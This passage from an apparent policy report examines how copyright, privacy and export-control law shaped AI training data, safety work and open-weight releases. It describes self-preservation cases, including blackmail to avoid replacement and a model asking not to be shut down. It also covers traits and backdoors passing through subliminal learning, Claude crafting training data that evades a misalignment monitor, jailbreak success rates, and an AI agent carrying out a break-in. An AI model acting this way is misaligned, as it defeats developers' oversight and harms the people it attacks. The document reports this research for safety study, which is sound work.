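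However, scarcity does not make distillation inevitable. In 2023, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, 2026).

### Model collapse

Synthetic text can free developers from legal limits on using human text only if models can keep learning from it. In *Nature* in July 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described a way this can fail, called model collapse. A model tends to lose rare patterns in its training data, and the next model cannot recover them if it learns only from the first model's output.

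Suppose one document in a collection of 1,000 describes a rare disease, and a model that imitates the collection perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. Each new document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being about the disease, so the chance that none of them is about it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. In that case, a model trained only on the new documents would learn nothing about the disease.

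Shumailov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, then training each new version on text generated by the previous one. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept a random tenth of the original data in every round, quality fell only slightly.

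Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers don't usually throw away their old data. In a simple mathematical model, replacing the data with new synthetic data each round makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so after ten rounds it is ten times the original. If developers instead add the synthetic data to everything collected so far, the error is at most about 1.55 times the original after ten rounds and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times.

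In their experiments with small language models, performance also got worse with replacement but not with accumulation. However, the experiments lasted only a few rounds, and the "real" data was a set of children's stories that OpenAI's models had written. Accumulation also requires the training set to grow each round. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues later held the set's size constant by sampling from the accumulated data. The models did worse than with full accumulation, but in most cases the error levelled off.

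Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues are more pessimistic. In 2024 they showed, using another simplified model, that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop results from improving as the dataset grows. They counted this as collapse even though results don't get steadily worse, and that definition partly explains why researchers disagree about how serious the problem is.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) covers hundreds of models and a single round of synthetic data, which is closer to what developers do. With enough data, models trained on a mix of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given level of prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on synthetic textbooks alone gave worse results on many subjects. Synthetic data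 therefore lets developers get more out of human text, but there is little evidence that they could train a leading general-purpose model without human text.

### How much of the turn law explains

The timing suggests that legal pressure was not the original cause. Researchers published methods for generating training examples in 2022, and phi-1 appeared in June 2023, before the main wave of lawsuits over books. Programmers had already sued Microsoft over its Copilot assistant by then, but phi-1 still learned from human-written code.

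How developers use synthetic data is stronger evidence. Most of Trinity Large's synthetic text consists of rephrased web pages, so its makers still had to copy the originals. A company that mainly wanted to escape copyright would have little reason to choose this method. But rephrasing may reduce word-for-word copying in a model's outputs, a legal benefit that a company facing lawsuits might prefer not to mention publicly.

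| Kind of synthetic data | Main reasons developers give | Likely role of law |
|---|---|---|
| Text written from scratch | Quality, and examples of reasoning | Small, except in datasets built for open release |
| Rephrased real text | Quality, and a shortage of human text | Small, through opt-outs and licence costs |
| A stronger model's outputs | Speed and cost | Mixed: chip controls encourage it and companies' terms discourage it |
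| Artificial records | Privacy and easier sharing | Large |

Nobody has measured how much of the overall turn to synthetic data legal pressure caused. The closest estimate comes from AI patents, which show a small shift towards data-saving methods after the GDPR, but that estimate covers several methods besides synthetic data and ends in 2021. For the large language models of 2025 and 2026, developers' accounts and the volume of rephrased web text suggest that most of the turn would have happened without legal pressure.

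## Did changes in data and training methods make models easier or harder to align?

Developers can make a model safer by choosing and writing its training text, and some techniques built for privacy or copyright help them do this. But legal pressure leads developers to consider who owns a text or whom it describes, while safety depends on what a model learns from it. Developers also increasingly use model-written text, a practice the law encouraged only slightly, and through it unwanted traits can pass from one model to another in ways that are hard to detect.

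### Adding examples of good conduct

During pretraining, language models read a lot about AI, including novels about murderous machines and research papers about deceptive models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this affects how a model behaves. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on about 550 billion tokens:

- one on ordinary web text
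- one on web text without most discussion of AI
- one on ordinary web text plus model-written documents about AI systems behaving badly
- one on ordinary web text plus model-written documents about AI systems behaving well

The added documents, which included mock news articles, research papers and stories, made up about 1 percent of the training text. The team then gave each model 4,174 situations and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The added documents covered the situations in questions drawn from articles but not in those drawn from textbooks.

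| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The result on the textbook questions makes it unlikely that the model had only memorised the right answers.

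All four models then went through the same later training, which taught them to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model given good examples. After this training, the model trained on text about bad conduct also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

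Developers can use this method without retraining a model from scratch. Adding good examples only in the last 1 percent of the base model's training took about a tenth as many examples as adding them throughout, and the misalignment rate after later training was 15.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent. But average scores on seven tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points.

The models were small and chose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The later training was also a weak baseline, because it concentrated on misuse, such as requests for toxic text, rather than on deception or power-seeking. The good examples did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.

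Anthropic reports a similar effect in its own models. Training Claude on a small set of conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas cut its rate of agentic misalignment to zero. Agentic misalignment is Anthropic's term for harmful acts by a model working as an agent, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being replaced.

Neither project was a response to copyright or privacy law. Both used model-written text because they needed examples that hardly anyone had written.

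### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Filtering works better for removing knowledge than for improving conduct. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to train models that knew little about biological weapons but were otherwise normal. They designed a filter with two stages:

- A program searches every document for terms from a list, which a language model drew up from about 24,000 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90 percent of the total, go straight into the training data.
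- A small classifier reads the others and rejects those it judges to be about dangerous biology.

Running the full filter took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model. For pretraining, the team was stricter and dropped every document the word list had flagged, 8.4 percent of the total. Models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance on one form of a test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

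The main advantage of the filtered models was that they resisted attempts to train the missing knowledge back in, even after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Several hundred steps of further training or fewer consistently undo the usual safeguards on open-weight models.

An attacker who can run 10,000 training steps can run more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data would be harder to get than computing power, since the test and training documents they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make. A government could afford that, though the cost might stop an individual.

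The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so a search tool could supply the knowledge that filtering had removed. The team's multiple-choice questions also covered only harmless knowledge related to weapons, and didn't test whether a model could help anyone build a weapon.

To go further than filtering, the team had Claude rewrite the dangerous biology documents to contain errors, then mixed these into the later part of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the rewritten documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

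Filtering has worked less well on behaviour. Two other teams found that removing toxic text from pretraining data sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behaviour after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, whereas a model can be rude or obey a harmful request without any precise knowledge. The experiment by Tice and colleagues partly fits this explanation. Removing discussion of AI improved the model's conduct, but much less than showing it examples of good conduct.

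### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

Unlearning is the clearest case of safety researchers adopting a compliance tool. It was developed partly to satisfy the right to erasure, and safety researchers later used it to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models. In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues published a set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, along with a method for removing that knowledge from a model. O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions to test their filter.

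They compared the filter with circuit breaking, a method that trains a small addition to the weights to scramble the model's internal activity when it reads dangerous text and leave that activity alone otherwise. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. But its effect rapidly disappeared when the team trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could remove the safeguard by accident.

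Filtering and circuit breaking work well together. Circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous information in a prompt, which filtering could not do. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

The weakness of unlearning matters most for open-weight models, which users can retrain. When a company keeps the weights on its own computers, users can't retrain the model unless the company sells that as a service, so even a shallow method gives some protection. Safety researchers can also leave weapons research out of the training data, because they know before training that they don't want it in the model. A company can rarely do this for erasure requests, because it doesn't know in advance who will make them.

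### Tracing behaviour to training text

Copyright owners can often find out whether an output resembles a particular work by searching for matching text. This search is less useful to safety researchers who want to know which documents made a model behave as it did, because those documents may have no words in common with the output.

In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how much one more copy of a passage in a model's training data would change the model's probability of giving a certain answer. One answer they studied, from a 52-billion-parameter model, contained a request not to be shut down. Science fiction about humanlike AI was prominent among the most influential passages, which fits what Tice and colleagues later found by experiment.

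This tracing technique comes from statistics and owes little to copyright law. The tools developers build for legal reasons, such as searches for copied code, would not find a story that had changed how a model responds to the prospect of being switched off. Tice and colleagues see tracing as a way to find the pretraining data that most affects alignment, but did not use it.

### Removable and locked parts

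FlexOlmo lets the owner of a dataset withdraw the part of the model that learned from it. A developer could use the same idea to isolate dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's paper *Beyond Data Filtering* describes one such method, which confines that knowledge to a subset of a model's weights so that the developer can easily remove it after training.

In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) object that designs like FlexOlmo protect a capability only if the developer withholds some of the weights, which defeats the purpose of an open release. They propose publishing all the weights but locking some of the model's abilities behind a key. The key is a list of weights to swap, such as a group in the third layer with a group in the ninth. Anyone can run the published weights as an ordinary model, and a user with the key can reorder them to get a model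 with extra abilities.

Swapping the weights of a finished model would ruin it, so the developer has to train both arrangements together:

- During pretraining, both arrangements learn from the same public text. The weights that the key moves, about 5 percent of the total, learn only from the private arrangement's errors. The public arrangement therefore comes to rely on the other 95 percent.
- The developer then freezes the 95 percent and trains the movable weights on private data, using the private arrangement.

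In the second step, training minimises L_private + β × D. L_private is the private arrangement's error on the private data, D measures how far the public arrangement's predictions have drifted, and β sets how much that drift counts. A high β helps preserve the public arrangement's predictions but makes it harder to teach the private arrangement anything new.

The team tested this with harmless substitutes for dangerous abilities. A model with 180 million parameters learned 400 facts about invented people, and it recalled all of them with the key but none without it. A 650-million-parameter model learned Spanish and how to follow instructions, and again showed these abilities only with the key. The pretraining overhead can be as low as about 5 percent, and the locked abilities resisted attempts to extract them by further training.

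Tests on models this small can't show whether the lock would hold for advanced virology. A leak of the key would also be irreversible, since nobody can recall published weights. El Feghali and colleagues mention that a developer might also lock away licensed data, but the design suits safety better than copyright. The locked knowledge stays in the weights everyone downloads, so a court that agreed with the Munich judges could still treat the public file as a copy.

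### Subliminal learning

Model collapse makes a model lose rare patterns from its training data, while subliminal learning gives a model a trait that its training text doesn't appear to contain. Hughes reports in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* that Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in 2026.

In the standard experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student" model on what is left. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than it did before the training.

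One explanation is that the same weights affect both which animals a model favours and which numbers it writes. Suppose a single weight influences how often a model names cats and how often it writes 747. Making the teacher favour cats moves this weight from 1.0 to 1.2, which also raises 747 from 2.0 to 2.4 percent of its numbers. A student that starts with the same weights writes 747 too rarely to match the teacher, so training pushes the student's weight towards 1.2, and the student begins to favour cats. In a model with different starting weights, 747 might depend on a weight that has nothing to do with animals.

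This explanation suggests that traits should pass only between copies of the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences would pass between two model families, Qwen and OLMo, and found no transfer in either direction.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) then varied these conditions one at a time, using small Pythia and OLMo models. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, and counted the students that favoured the animal more than any control did.

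| How teacher and student were related | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

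The effect can therefore occur without shared starting weights, but it is then usually small. The percentages come from a wide range of training settings, so they don't show how often transfer would happen in normal use.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust even between copies of the same model. LoRA adapts a model by training a small addition to its frozen weights. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4 percent of its answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as its training, and in 12.9 percent without them. Before that training, the model's rate was 8.9 percent.

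Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model. That model has only 160 million parameters and was not trained as a chatbot, whereas Nief and colleagues mainly used chat models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. The difference in models may explain the difference in results. Neither study establishes what happens in the far larger models that companies sell.

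The traits can be more serious than a favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students acquired abilities as well as backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. In one test, training on unrelated data raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. Reading a teacher's outputs may not reveal to a developer that the teacher is misaligned.

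Tang and colleagues cite two other studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, even after the researchers had removed obvious references to them. Such prose is closer than number lists to the synthetic textbooks and rewritten web pages that developers train on. Traits also passed more reliably when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. Developers have those probabilities for their own models and for open-weight ones, but rarely in full for a competitor's closed model.

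Contract terms that forbid competitors to train on a model's outputs may therefore have the unintended effect of making subliminal learning more likely. They give developers who comply more reason to use their own earlier models as teachers, and subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student share weights from the same base model. A developer who secretly distils a rival's model breaks the rival's terms but probably runs less risk of subliminal learning.

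### Screened data that still causes misalignment

Developers usually screen training data for harmful content, often with another model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) tested how far such screening can be trusted. The researchers had Claude write training text meant to misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor much like the ones Anthropic relies on. Claude could practise against the monitor without limit.

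Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, since a real attacker would not normally be able to practise on the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences. The test shows that harmless-looking data can be harmful, but it did not measure how often developers come across such data by accident.

A copyright check would not help here, because a model-written story can be properly licensed, infringe nobody's rights, and still teach a model to behave badly.

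### Legal filters and safety filters

A copyright filter selects documents by ownership and a safety filter by content, so they often disagree.

| Document | Filter that keeps only openly licensed text | Filter for dangerous biology |
|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed paper on making a virus spread more easily | Keeps it | Drops it |
| New romance novel | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Cycling blog with no licence | Drops it | Keeps it |
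| Court decision on a property dispute | Keeps it | Keeps it |

Selecting training data by licence could increase the share of dangerous material in it, because scientists often publish under open licences and novelists rarely do. Suppose a collection of 1,000 documents includes 10 on dangerous biology. If 8 of those 10 have open licences, but only 192 of the other 990 do, a copyright filter leaves 200 documents, and the dangerous share rises from 1 to 4 percent. If a developer then trains on this smaller collection five times to make up for the lost text, the model is trained on a dangerous document 40 times, compared with 10 times in one pass through the full collection.

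These numbers are invented, but the Common Pile does contain many research papers and few blogs, and its developers had to repeat some of its sources many times. Opt-outs may have the opposite effect. When Fan and colleagues left out medical sites that had blocked crawlers, their model knew slightly less about biomedical research. But owners block crawlers to protect their sites, so leaving those sites out removes useful medical information along with anything dangerous.

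The net effect of copyright filtering on a model's conduct is unknown, and even harder to predict. Filtering removes most modern science fiction and news reports, including many stories about dangerous AI. Based on the experiment on AI discussion, removing those stories could make a model somewhat better behaved. But filtering also removes ordinary fiction in which people face moral choices, and it keeps openly licensed research papers about deceptive models.

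Licence rules for synthetic data have a similar limitation. MixtureVitae requires synthetic text to come from permissively licensed models, which protects the dataset from a contract claim, but a permissive licence is not evidence that the model that generated the text is well aligned.

Filters for copyrighted or personal data and filters for dangerous content use some of the same tools. A developer that already records where each document came from, removes duplicates and runs classifiers over the whole collection can add a filter for dangerous biology with little extra work. Copyright and privacy law give developers a reason to build such a system, but developers also build them to improve data quality.

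### Comparing models trained on licensed and unlicensed text

The simplest test of whether copyright-safe data helps or harms alignment would be to train two models that differ only in the legal status of their text. Kandpal and colleagues did this on a small scale for the Common Pile, but tested knowledge and reasoning, not behavior. No published study seems to have made the same comparison for alignment.

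The closest available pair of models comes from the Talkie project. Its main model has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) notes that all of this text is out of copyright in the United States. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the project also released a modern model with the same design and amount of training computation so that researchers can compare the two.

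Even a careful comparison of the Talkie models would provide little evidence about the effects of copyright. The older model was trained on books that don't mention computers, let alone chatbots, and it learned the manners and prejudices of their time. If it behaved better or worse than the modern model, the age of its books would be a more likely reason than their copyright status.

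## Did export controls make models easier or harder to oversee?

Chip controls leave Chinese developers with less computing power, which may slow them down and give everyone else more time to prepare. The controls may also give those developers more reason to publish their models' weights, which makes the models easier to study but impossible to withdraw. The evidence for a slowdown is stronger, since DeepSeek itself complained of a lack of chips. The evidence that the controls encouraged openness is weak, so their share of the blame or credit for what Chinese open-weight models do is uncertain and probably modest.

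The Chinese company Moonshot shows how the two effects could be linked. It introduced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. It published the model's weights that month, which allowed other companies to serve the customers it had turned away. But Moonshot had already published the weights of earlier models, including Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, so this shortage does not explain its general policy of publishing weights.

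### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block it with filters, ban users and withdraw the model. Publishing the model's weights permanently ends all of these options, as the British government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anyone can then keep a copy, share it and run it where nobody is monitoring.

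The safeguards inside the weights remain, but anyone who has the weights can undo them. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its weights, and further adjustments can reverse that training. Refusal training also leaves most of the model's knowledge in place, so a model that no longer refuses harmful requests can help with them.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed data related to cyberattacks from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept the model's general coding skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that another Chinese developer, Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Chinese developers can therefore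 reduce the risks of open release while the chip controls are in force.

### The US government's evaluations

The most detailed public tests of Chinese models come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one test, agents in a simulated environment encountered malicious instructions designed to divert them from their tasks. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow them. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware inside the simulation.

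| Chinese model | Results published | Main findings on safety |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | With a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round safeguards, it answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | It agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, and 7% in English |
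| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | No publicly available hijacking attack succeeded, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests |

CAISI is not a neutral party, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issues the chip controls, and a White House plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates". However, CAISI has also reported results that favour Chinese developers. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

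The design of the tests also affects the comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used downloaded copies of the Chinese models, run on CAISI's own servers. It tested the safeguards of the closed American models with their developers' filters switched on, as the public uses them. This fairly measures what an attacker would face, but it doesn't show which company trained its model more carefully.

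A test from outside government partly supports CAISI's findings. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. The model is apparently more likely to refuse requests that sound criminal than dangerous tasks that don't.

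There is little sign that the export controls caused weak safeguards by limiting developers' supply of chips. Refusal training takes far less computing power than pretraining. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI tested, although its developer worked under the same controls. A developer's priorities probably matter more than its supply of chips.

### Who waits when a company withholds its weights

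People who want to keep weights private usually argue that this delays attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whom it delays most. A well-funded attacker who can't download one model may steal it, distil it or use a foreign equivalent, while a small hospital defending its network may have none of these options.

In the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate λ. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). If publication would give the group a capability worth q, the expected gain at time t is:

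q × e^(−λt)

Commey assumes, for illustration, that sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute for an unpublished model at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. After one year without publication, 39 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so immediate publication would help defenders more if the capability is equally useful to both. But it would help opportunistic attackers most, because they have almost no other way to get such a model.

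Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards ranked best in 43.6 percent of them, giving selected defenders a head start before publication in 31.3 percent, keeping the weights private in 18.3 percent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These figures aren't probabilities, because the inputs were assumed rather than measured. With wider ranges for the inputs, keeping the weights private ranked best almost as often as publishing them with safeguards.

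In the model, chip controls lengthen the wait for a substitute by slowing training in China, but Commey notes that they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing an AI model it has already trained. Once it does, anyone with enough hardware has a substitute, and an American company protects much less by withholding a similar model. Hardware still matters, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3.

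A July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how restrictions on commercial models can delay defenders. The intruder was an autonomous agent, and OpenAI later identified one of its own internal research models, running with reduced safeguards, as the main driver of the attack. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agent, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Its team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the records private.

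The episode is one case without a controlled comparison. It also doesn't show that the weights had to be public, because a company could give vetted defenders a private copy.

### What researchers learn from open weights

Outside researchers can examine the internal activity of an open-weight model, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later on the same model. With a closed model, they usually see only the outputs, and the company may change or retire it. UK AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights.

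Researchers have used Chinese models to make several important alignment findings. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues demonstrated emergent misalignment in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder as well as in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Later that year, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced it in a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters, which takes much less computing power to study. They also found a pattern of internal activity in a larger Qwen model and showed that removing this pattern made the bad behaviour much rarer. Outsiders could not have done that with GPT-4o. Researchers studying subliminal learning have relied on Qwen models too.

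Most of this work could probably have been done without Chinese models, though more slowly or with weaker ones. Turner and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in Llama and Gemma, which are American models. In December 2026, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. That gap matters less for experiments on small models, which many researchers prefer because they are cheap to run.

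### Where safety behaviour sits in a mixture of experts

Most leading Chinese models are mixtures of experts. If refusals depended on a few experts, a harmful request that the router sent to other experts might get an answer. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEAL* that this weakness is real, because such a model's safety depends on which experts are active.

However, refusals don't seem to come from a few easily identified experts. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) studied three models, none of them Chinese, and found refusal behaviour spread unevenly across the whole model. Single experts could produce a lot of it, but the experts that the router chose more often for harmful requests did not reliably show where it came from. A developer who protected only those apparent "safety experts" would therefore leave much of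 the behaviour unprotected.

Meng and colleagues propose strengthening the shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. In four Chinese models, safety-related components were 63 to 89 percent as dense in the shared experts as in the others. The team trained additions to the shared experts equal to at most 0.25 percent of each model's parameters. This reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 60 percent and lowered average scores on five ability tests by at most 1.4 percent. The method makes an open-weight model harder to misuse but can't make its safeguards permanent.

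The same design may help developers remove dangerous knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method called REX, which moves hazardous knowledge into particular experts so that a developer can remove those experts. The researchers tested it with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Model | Hazardous biology, before and after | General knowledge, before and after |
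|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% → 32.4% | 82.4% → 77.2% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% → 29.6% | 85.0% → 81.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% → 33.6% | 74.3% → 68.7% |

REX lowered general knowledge scores by four to six points. RMU, an existing unlearning method, lowered them less on Qwen3.5 but left the hazardous score at 44.1 percent. On Gemma 4, RMU did better than REX on both measures.

These strengths and weaknesses matter little in judging the export controls, because Chinese developers would probably have used mixtures of experts anyway. Google, Meta and OpenAI have published models with the same basic design.

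Lower prices are a more plausible consequence of the controls, to the extent that they pushed developers towards efficiency. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro didn't get as far. Cheap models help network defenders as well as attackers.

### How far behind open models are

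Export controls might allow more time for safety work if they slow Chinese developers. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag behind closed models roughly indicates how much time is at stake. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when Moonshot published its weights a month earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

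Other measurements give longer gaps, especially for hacking. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, then the best open model on the research group Epoch AI's index of hacking skills. Epoch AI had put the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
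|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old, but CAISI also used private tests. *How far behind are open models?* similarly found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so public results probably make open models look stronger than they are. Developers of closed models may also have better models that they haven't released,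 which would make the true gap longer.

### Buying time or speeding up a race

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that if chip controls give the United States a clear lead, its developers can use part of that lead to work on understanding their models before they build more powerful ones. Without a lead, a company that pauses for safety work may fear that a Chinese rival will overtake it. Delaying rivals also gives defenders what UK AISI calls "preparation time" to repair software before attackers can use equally capable open models.

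But the controls didn't create the whole gap. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* points out that developers of open models have much smaller budgets than their closed rivals, which would hold them back even with unrestricted access to chips. If Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been two months behind without the controls, they added one month to its three-month lag. Raschka's figures also don't show a steadily growing lead. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in January 2025, compared with 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Distillation of American models may have hidden some of the controls' effect by helping Chinese developers catch up.

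Gaining time helps safety only if someone spends it on safety. A company with a three-month lead can use those months to test its models or to extend its lead.

Critics argue that the controls make a race more likely. Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo wrote in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that there could be no winners in an AI arms race between the United States and China, and called for cooperation. On this view, a country that expects to lose access to foreign chips will invest more in its own and be less willing to share information about risks. Developers on both sides may then cut safety work to avoid falling behind. But China was already promoting its own chip industry and American companies were already competing with one another before the controls began in October 2022, so the controls may have added to the race but did not start it.

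Despite its rivalry with the United States, China proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities. If the final rules also covered published model weights, they could prevent some releases that American chip controls cannot.

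## Have these laws helped or hindered safety testing and monitoring?

These laws have mostly hindered safety testing and monitoring. Criminal law keeps developers from checking directly whether a model will produce child sexual abuse images, and terms of service let companies ban outsiders who probe a model's safeguards. Copyright lawsuits have given developers a reason to hide their training data, although they have also revealed some of it. Privacy law gives companies a reason to delete the records that investigators need after an incident.

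### Testing for child abuse images

Developers normally test a safeguard by trying to defeat it, a practice called red teaming. If the safeguard is meant to block child abuse images, a tester who defeats it has created an illegal image. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) explained that developers therefore could not carry out such tests, and that images could be removed only after someone had made and shared them.

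Most companies have relied instead on methods that the UK's AI Security Institute calls indirect and imperfect in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. For example, a developer can test whether a model will make sexual images of adults, which is generally legal, and guess from the result how it would treat a request involving a child. But a model may have separate safeguards for the two, so passing the test on adult images proves little about how it would handle requests involving children.

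Child-protection groups have the same problem. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF Response to DSIT Consultation* (2026) describes chatbot pages on the open web that displayed images of known abuse victims. The foundation's analysts could report the images but could not test whether the chatbots themselves generated such material, because this was beyond its legal remit.

### The UK's authorised testers

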